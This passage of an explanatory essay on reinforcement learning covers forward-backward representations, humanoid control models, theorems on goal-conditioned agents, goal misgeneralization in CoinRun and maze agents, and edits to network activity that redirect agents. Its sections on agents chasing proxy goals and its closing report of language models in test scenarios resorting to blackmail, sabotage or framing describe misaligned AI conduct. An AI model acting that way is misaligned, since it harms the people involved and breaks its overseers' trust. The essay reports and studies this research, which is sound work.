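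The model also makes outcome devaluation harder to interpret. A rat that stops pressing a lever once it is full could be reading cached values with a lower weight on food, rather than searching or using a predictive map. In one experiment, after rats had eaten their fill of a food, their dopamine response to the lever for that food was already lower on the first trial, before they received the food again.

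Reweighting does not handle every change in reward. If food moves to a new place, the stored food values become wrong, whereas a successor representation needs only a new list of rewards. Using nausea to make a rat dislike one food may cause a similar problem, since the rat still needs food in general. The rat could adjust by reweighting only if it had a separate value for that food.

### Forward-backward representations

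A library of policies covers only the goals its designers included. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier's forward-backward representation, introduced in 2021, aims to learn good behaviour for a continuous range of rewards before anyone specifies one. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues describe the method and apply it to a simulated human body in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025).

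Each policy has a label z, which is a list of d numbers. The network learns two further lists of the same length. The forward list F(s,a,z) summarizes where the agent will go after taking action a in situation s and then following policy z. The backward list B(s′) describes situation s′ as a destination. Training adjusts them so that

expected visits to s′ ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. To turn a reward into a label, the program takes a sample of situations from the data, multiplies each one's backward list by its reward, and averages the results:

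z = average of r(s)B(s)

As with a predictive map, multiplying expected visits by rewards and summing gives an action's value, which here equals F(s,a,z) · z. Policy z takes the action with the highest value, and training has already improved each policy for its own z, so when given a new reward, the agent computes z and acts. To specify a goal such as a body pose, the user can set z to the backward list of that pose.

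Unlike an ordinary predictive map, F changes with the goal. If the reward at Y rises, z changes, and a well-trained network then predicts that going Left from Start will lead to Y. So the method can, in principle, pass policy revaluation. With enough dimensions and data that cover every situation, it can learn an optimal policy for any reward.

### Humanoids that accept a reward, a pose or a motion

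Tirinzoni and colleagues' model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated body through 69 control signals. It practised in the simulator without a task, while a second network rewarded it for moving like the people in about 29 hours of motion recordings. The researchers then tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses and 990 recorded motions that it had not trained on. They compared it with programs trained separately for each reward, pose or motion.

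| Test | Trained for that task alone | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New motions followed to the end | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The researchers also tried a planner that searched with an exact model of the body. It scored 178.5 on the reward tasks, about the same as the larger Meta Motivo, but took at least 30 minutes for a 10-second episode. The smaller Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds, including the time to compute z. Meta Motivo's stored behaviour therefore matched a slow search on these tasks, even though its training had not included the rewards. Programs trained for a single reward scored much higher than the planner, so the planner's score was not the best possible.

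Fifty people compared clips of the smaller Meta Motivo with clips of the program trained for each reward, and judged that the two succeeded about equally often, even though Meta Motivo earned less reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of the reward tasks and the other program in 4 per cent. The reward functions did not score natural movement, but Meta Motivo had learned it from the recordings.

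*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. A single policy could follow motions, take up poses and pursue rewards without retraining. To prepare the policy for the real robot, the researchers varied the simulated robot's weight, friction and other properties during training, and gave the policy only what the robot's own sensors could measure.

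Their simulation results suggest that realistic conditions make the task harder. A version with complete information and fixed physics earned an average of 299 on the reward tasks. The version meant for the real robot earned 222 under varied physics and 207 in a different simulator.

When the robot did poorly at a task, Li and colleagues could often improve its performance by trying different values of z in a few simulated episodes, leaving the network unchanged. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains that this can help because training errors can lead the averaging formula to a poor z even when the network contains a better policy for the same reward. Searching for a better z improved on Tirinzoni and colleagues' method for the simulated body. These programs therefore still benefit from search, but they search over stored behaviours instead of individual actions.

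### Rewards, data and physics that training left out

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proved that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of situation and action. A robot has infinitely many such combinations. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards.

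For example, suppose the network gives X and Y the same backward list and both are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 at X and −1 at Y then produces a z of zero, because the two contributions cancel, so the agent cannot represent the goal of seeking X and avoiding Y. The proof does not show that such failures affect the rewards people care about.

Training is also unstable, because F predicts where policy z goes while policy z depends on F. In an environment with just three situations, Zheng and colleagues found that the method had not settled on the correct answer after 100,000 updates. They proposed a simpler version that predicts the results of the fixed behaviour that produced the data, then chooses the best action given those predictions.

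This version is less flexible in theory. Like the random-policy map in the first section, its estimates can be wrong for a goal that requires several new choices in a row. But it scored higher than the original method in 8 of 10 simulated domains, and about 1.4 times as high on average. With a four-legged robot, it scored 645, compared with 246 for the original. Training errors seem to have lowered the original method's scores on these tasks more than its larger range of policies raised them.

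*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a network's quality also depends on how much of the environment its training data cover. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that when coverage is poor, the network tends to collapse to a few policies of little use. Meta Motivo had trouble with movements on the ground, which differ greatly from most of its recordings.

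A new z gives the network no information about changes in the environment. Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found that a standard forward-backward network cannot produce reasonable policies for environments that work differently from one another, because the policies interfere. They added a component that infers from experience how the current environment works, which raised returns to up to twice those of other methods. Li and colleagues similarly gave their policy a history of recent movements. Both agents handle changed conditions through an input separate from the goal.

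### What a policy for many goals reveals about the world

A policy that takes the goal as an input is called goal-conditioned. Forward-backward policies are one kind, but a designer can also train a network directly on many goals. In Tirinzoni and colleagues' comparison, one network trained this way reached 44 per cent of the poses and followed 91 per cent of the new motions.

A goal-conditioned policy can be trained without a world model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if the policy is sufficiently competent, anyone who can give it different goals and observe the actions it chooses can work out what each action leads to.

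The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, the agent can get from any one to any other, and the rules never change.
- The agent sees its situation fully and does not act at random.
- Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

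In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is either to go left first and then see the door open at most k times in 20 presses, or to go right first and then see it open more than k times. The agent cannot influence the door, so if it is perfectly competent, its first move shows which result is more likely. The door has a 42 per cent chance of opening at most 5 times and a 61 per cent chance of opening at most 6 times, so the agent will go right when k is 5 and left when k is 6. An observer who sees it switch at 6 can estimate the probability as 6/20, or 0.3.

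For any transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01 it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be quite competent without accurate knowledge of rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any of this information, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

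They also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot fully observe their situation. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that do not act at random, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n.

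The result for agents with limited sight is surprising, since an agent might not be able to tell its situations apart at all. The result holds because the goals still refer to the true situations. In the proof, the agent can move at random after its first action, so it only needs to know which bet is better. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

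The proofs depend on giving one policy many different goals and comparing its choices, which isn't possible with a policy trained for a single goal. AlphaZero's policy head, for example, has no input for changing the goal from winning to losing. Distillation for one goal can therefore discard knowledge of what actions lead to, but a policy distilled across enough multi-step goals has to preserve that knowledge in some form.

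But the theorem does not show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan, or that it will notice a change. If the door began to open 60 per cent of the time, a policy that had stopped learning and did not respond to its recent experience would keep making the same first moves, and the observer would still estimate 0.3. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

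### Who sets the goal

In all these designs, something outside the stored predictions or policies can change the goal.

| Design | What training stores | Where the current goal is | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | Expected features under each stored policy | The weights w | A programmer, or a regression on observed rewards |
| Reward Bases | Expected amounts of each kind of reward | The needs m | Hunger, thirst and other bodily states |
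| Forward-backward representation | Predictions and policies for many values of z | The label z | A user's reward function, target pose or recorded motion |
| Other goal-conditioned policies | An action for each situation and goal | The goal input | A user or another program |

The agent also pursues things that the input does not specify. Meta Motivo's training rewarded human-like movement whatever the value of z, and Li and colleagues added penalties for behaviour that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. These preferences became part of the policy, so a user who asks for a fast run gets one that also reflects the recordings and the penalties, and has no separate setting to turn them off.

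An agent may also underuse its goal input, as the language agents in *EVOKE* often did. Training determines how strongly the input affects behaviour, and it rewards using the input only if different goals call for different actions. If every training episode has the same goal, a network that ignores its goal input can earn as much reward as one that follows it.

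## Maze and CoinRun agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent that always finds its reward in the same place can do perfectly well in training by learning to go to that place and ignoring the reward. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

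In goal misgeneralization, an agent still acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. An agent that gets lost or stuck fails in a different way. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues estimated the probability that an agent's path through a small grid came from pursuing some square rather than following an arbitrary rule. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked efficiently to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed.

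Many coins lie on the way to the end of a CoinRun level, so counting how often an agent gets the coin can overstate how often it goes for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### A critic that favours the wall and a policy that runs through it

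Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. Each agent has a critic, which estimates state values and helps train the actor, or policy. Only the actor selects actions. The agent therefore caches both a policy and state values, and the researchers examined each separately.

They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

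They then replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that looked one step ahead and followed these estimates should have stopped there. The actor instead kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

So the two caches did not match each other or the reward. Training could not have exposed this, because every successful episode ended at a coin beside the wall. The critic had never received feedback about the area beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may be little more than guesses. Still, anyone who had looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

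### How rare the revealing levels can be

Some variety in the coin's position during training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere.

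Maze agents needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents kept heading for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent may still learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese when a few training levels put the cheese elsewhere. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score can therefore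 produce an agent that ignores the cheese. In their experiments, agents went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training levels. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, placing the cheese outside the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough.

One remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below the best possible score. An agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Agents trained this way learned to seek the cheese even when it was away from the corner in only 1 per cent of the underlying levels. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

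### Preferences that survive retraining

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, changed the goal partway through training and examined what remained of the old one. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object, either a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

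Brown and Young measured each agent's preferences by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs for 100 episodes each, and included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

The agents' preferences were surprisingly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often an agent will choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring object was the one the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some mazes. Still, the 108 original agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so nothing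 had required them to rank objects consistently.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found a strong effect of colour in a different maze task, where an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature becomes the goal seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours, and probably on the network too.

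Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. But the mazes in the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent lost no reward by keeping its old preference. The result does not show that the preference would have survived if pursuing blue diamonds had reduced the agent's reward. This resembles the Local Change Adaptation test, in which a learner's values for distant places stay the same because it does not revisit them.

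### A model of how old goals persist

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, and simulates how training changes them. In the simplest version, each number is the weight of one colour or shape, and the value V of an object is the sum of its two weights. The probability that the agent reaches the object, rather than wandering until time runs out, is

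p = exp(V) / [1 + exp(V)]

Each stage of simulated training adjusts the weights to increase

p + τ × [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The second term favours some randomness, and τ sets how much. V would otherwise grow for ever, but this term stops the increase at 1/τ. If the goal starts below that value, training raises the weights of the goal's own colour and shape by equal amounts until the goal reaches it.

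For example, let 1/τ be 2 and let every weight start at zero:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, training on red crosses doesn't change the old weights, because red crosses share no features with blue diamonds. In the third row, red already has a weight of 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only one more point, which is split equally between red and cross. Red ends up with a higher weight than it would after training on red crosses alone, and cross ends up with a lower one. Brown and Young found both effects in their agents. Psychologists call the second effect blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

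In this simple version, the agent values red diamonds (2.5) more than red crosses (2), although its latest training rewarded only red crosses.

The full model also has a matrix S, which lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. If φ is a list that marks the object's features and w holds the ten hidden numbers, then V = φ · Sw, and training on a goal until its value settles changes w to

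w + [(1/τ − V) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, including the entries of S, to all 298 agents. The fitted learning rate was highest for crosses, at 8.9. Among the features used as goals, it was lowest for black, at 1.6, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

The model identified the preferred object in 79 to 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, depending on how Brown and Young treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the latest goal was right in 72 to 77 per cent. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than random guessing did. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model. The agents' choices therefore depended a good deal on which goals they had trained on, but usually little on the order.

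The evidence comes from one kind of network, one training method and one run per agent. Brown and Young inferred the scores and weights from the agents' choices, so these describe behaviour and do not show that the network stores a number for "blue".

### Redirecting an agent by changing its activity

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside the network of one of Langosco's maze agents. The agent had trained in mazes with cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

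This agent pursued the wrong goal only some of the time. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three measurements, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its destination with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance.

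About halfway through, the network has 128 "channels" of activity, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 channels, the researchers saw high activity at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

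Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing a single number out of 32,768. When they set one point in one of these channels to a high value, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere, and it was harder for places far from the agent's usual route to the top right. To measure success, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

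### Plans inside a Sokoban policy

More recent studies have used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, to find plans inside agents that learned from reward alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no separate world model or search program. They trained simple readouts of its internal activity to predict the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions often traced a route from each box to a target. The readouts became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which suggests that the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

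Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added activity to the agent's network that marked the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with ranges covering the network's three layers.

| Route that the researchers changed | Activity taken from the readouts | Random activity of similar strength |
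|---|---|---|
| The agent's own walk | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

Activity from the readouts worked much more often than the random edits, which is the evidence that the researchers had found the plan. A changed route alone is not enough to show this, because some of the random edits also diverted the agent.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined a similar agent and found 59 channels that represent future moves directly. Erasing what these channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The network built plans by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The connections that extended the paths encoded how each move changes a position, which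 is part of a world model. Negative activity at obstacles made the network drop the last steps of a blocked path and try another.

A network trained only to output good actions can therefore do something like search. This should help it when the walls or targets move, because its input includes them. It would probably not help if the reward changed, for instance if boxes now had to end up in corners. The agent's input would not include the new rule, so it should still plan routes to the targets.

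### What an edit can establish

If researchers change part of a network's activity without changing the image on the screen, and the agent moves differently, then that activity influences its behaviour. Reading information out of the activity cannot show this, because the network may not use that information.

But the edit does not show that the edited channels store the goal. These channels register where the cheese is, so raising the activity at another point may work like showing the network cheese in a different place. The tendency to approach cheese may lie in later layers. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the activity associated with cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

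The Sokoban edits instead changed the agent's plan without changing its goal. The agent still pushed every box onto a target but took a longer route.

An edit that made an agent pursue a different kind of object, wherever that object was, would be better evidence of a changed goal. Brown and Young's agents would suit this test. If researchers could weaken a preference for blue inside the network, the agent should choose blue objects less often in every pair that contains one, and still find its way around the maze.

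Edits can also work in one direction only. Subtracting the cheese activity made Mini and colleagues' agent much less likely to seek cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. Adding activity associated with the top right corner drew the agent towards it, but subtracting that activity did not keep the agent away. Neither pattern seems to be a simple measure of how strongly the agent pursues the cheese or the corner, because adding and subtracting such a measure should have had opposite effects.

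### Three meanings of "where the goal is"

The question of where an agent's goal resides can have three answers:

- The specified goal is what the training reward paid for. It is in the training program, and the trained agent may have no access to it.
- The pursued goal is what the agent's behaviour aims at in new conditions. Observers infer it from choices, and several goals may fit the same choices until a new test separates them.
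- The control point is the part inside the agent that changes the pursuit when someone alters it.

These can differ even within one agent:

| Agent | Specified goal | Pursued goal in new conditions | Control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | The coin | The far right of the level | Unknown |
| Maze network | The cheese | The cheese in some mazes, the corner in others | Activity that tracks the cheese, among other parts |
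| Brown and Young's agent with two stages of training | Blue diamonds, then red crosses | Objects that resemble either goal | Unknown |
| Sokoban agent | Boxes on targets | Boxes on targets | Unknown for the goal; activity that represents routes, for the plan |

When an agent takes its goal as an input, changing that input is an obvious way to control it. Some of the dispute over AlphaZero's reward arises because people use one word for both the goal specified for a system and the goal it pursues.

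A policy can pursue a goal, and can be redirected by editing its network, without a value output. In PPO, the critic affects the actor during training but isn't used to choose actions afterwards, so the trained CoinRun agent would still run to the right if someone deleted the critic's output. The edits to the maze network would also still work without a value estimate, because they changed the probabilities of its moves through the layers that lead to the policy's output. Such a policy has no stored estimate of how good the coin or the corner is, yet it can pursue either one around obstacles it has never seen. The critic may have helped shape the policy in training, so this does not show that the same goal would have developed without one.

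All these agents learned directly from reward, so they show what a cached policy can come to pursue but do not test distillation from search. Copying a search might not prevent the CoinRun mistake. A search using the true reward would go right on every training level, because the coin was always at the right end. To a policy trained to copy them, those moves would not show whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

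One possible remedy is to train on the reasons as well as the actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried something similar in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the assistant's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A dataset about a tenth as large, in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas, did equally well on these tests and better on a broader audit. This fits the idea that training on correct actions alone doesn't determine which reasons a model learns for them. But Kutasov and colleagues did not measure cached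 values or predictive maps, so their result is only an analogy for a learner that stores actions without the reasons behind them.
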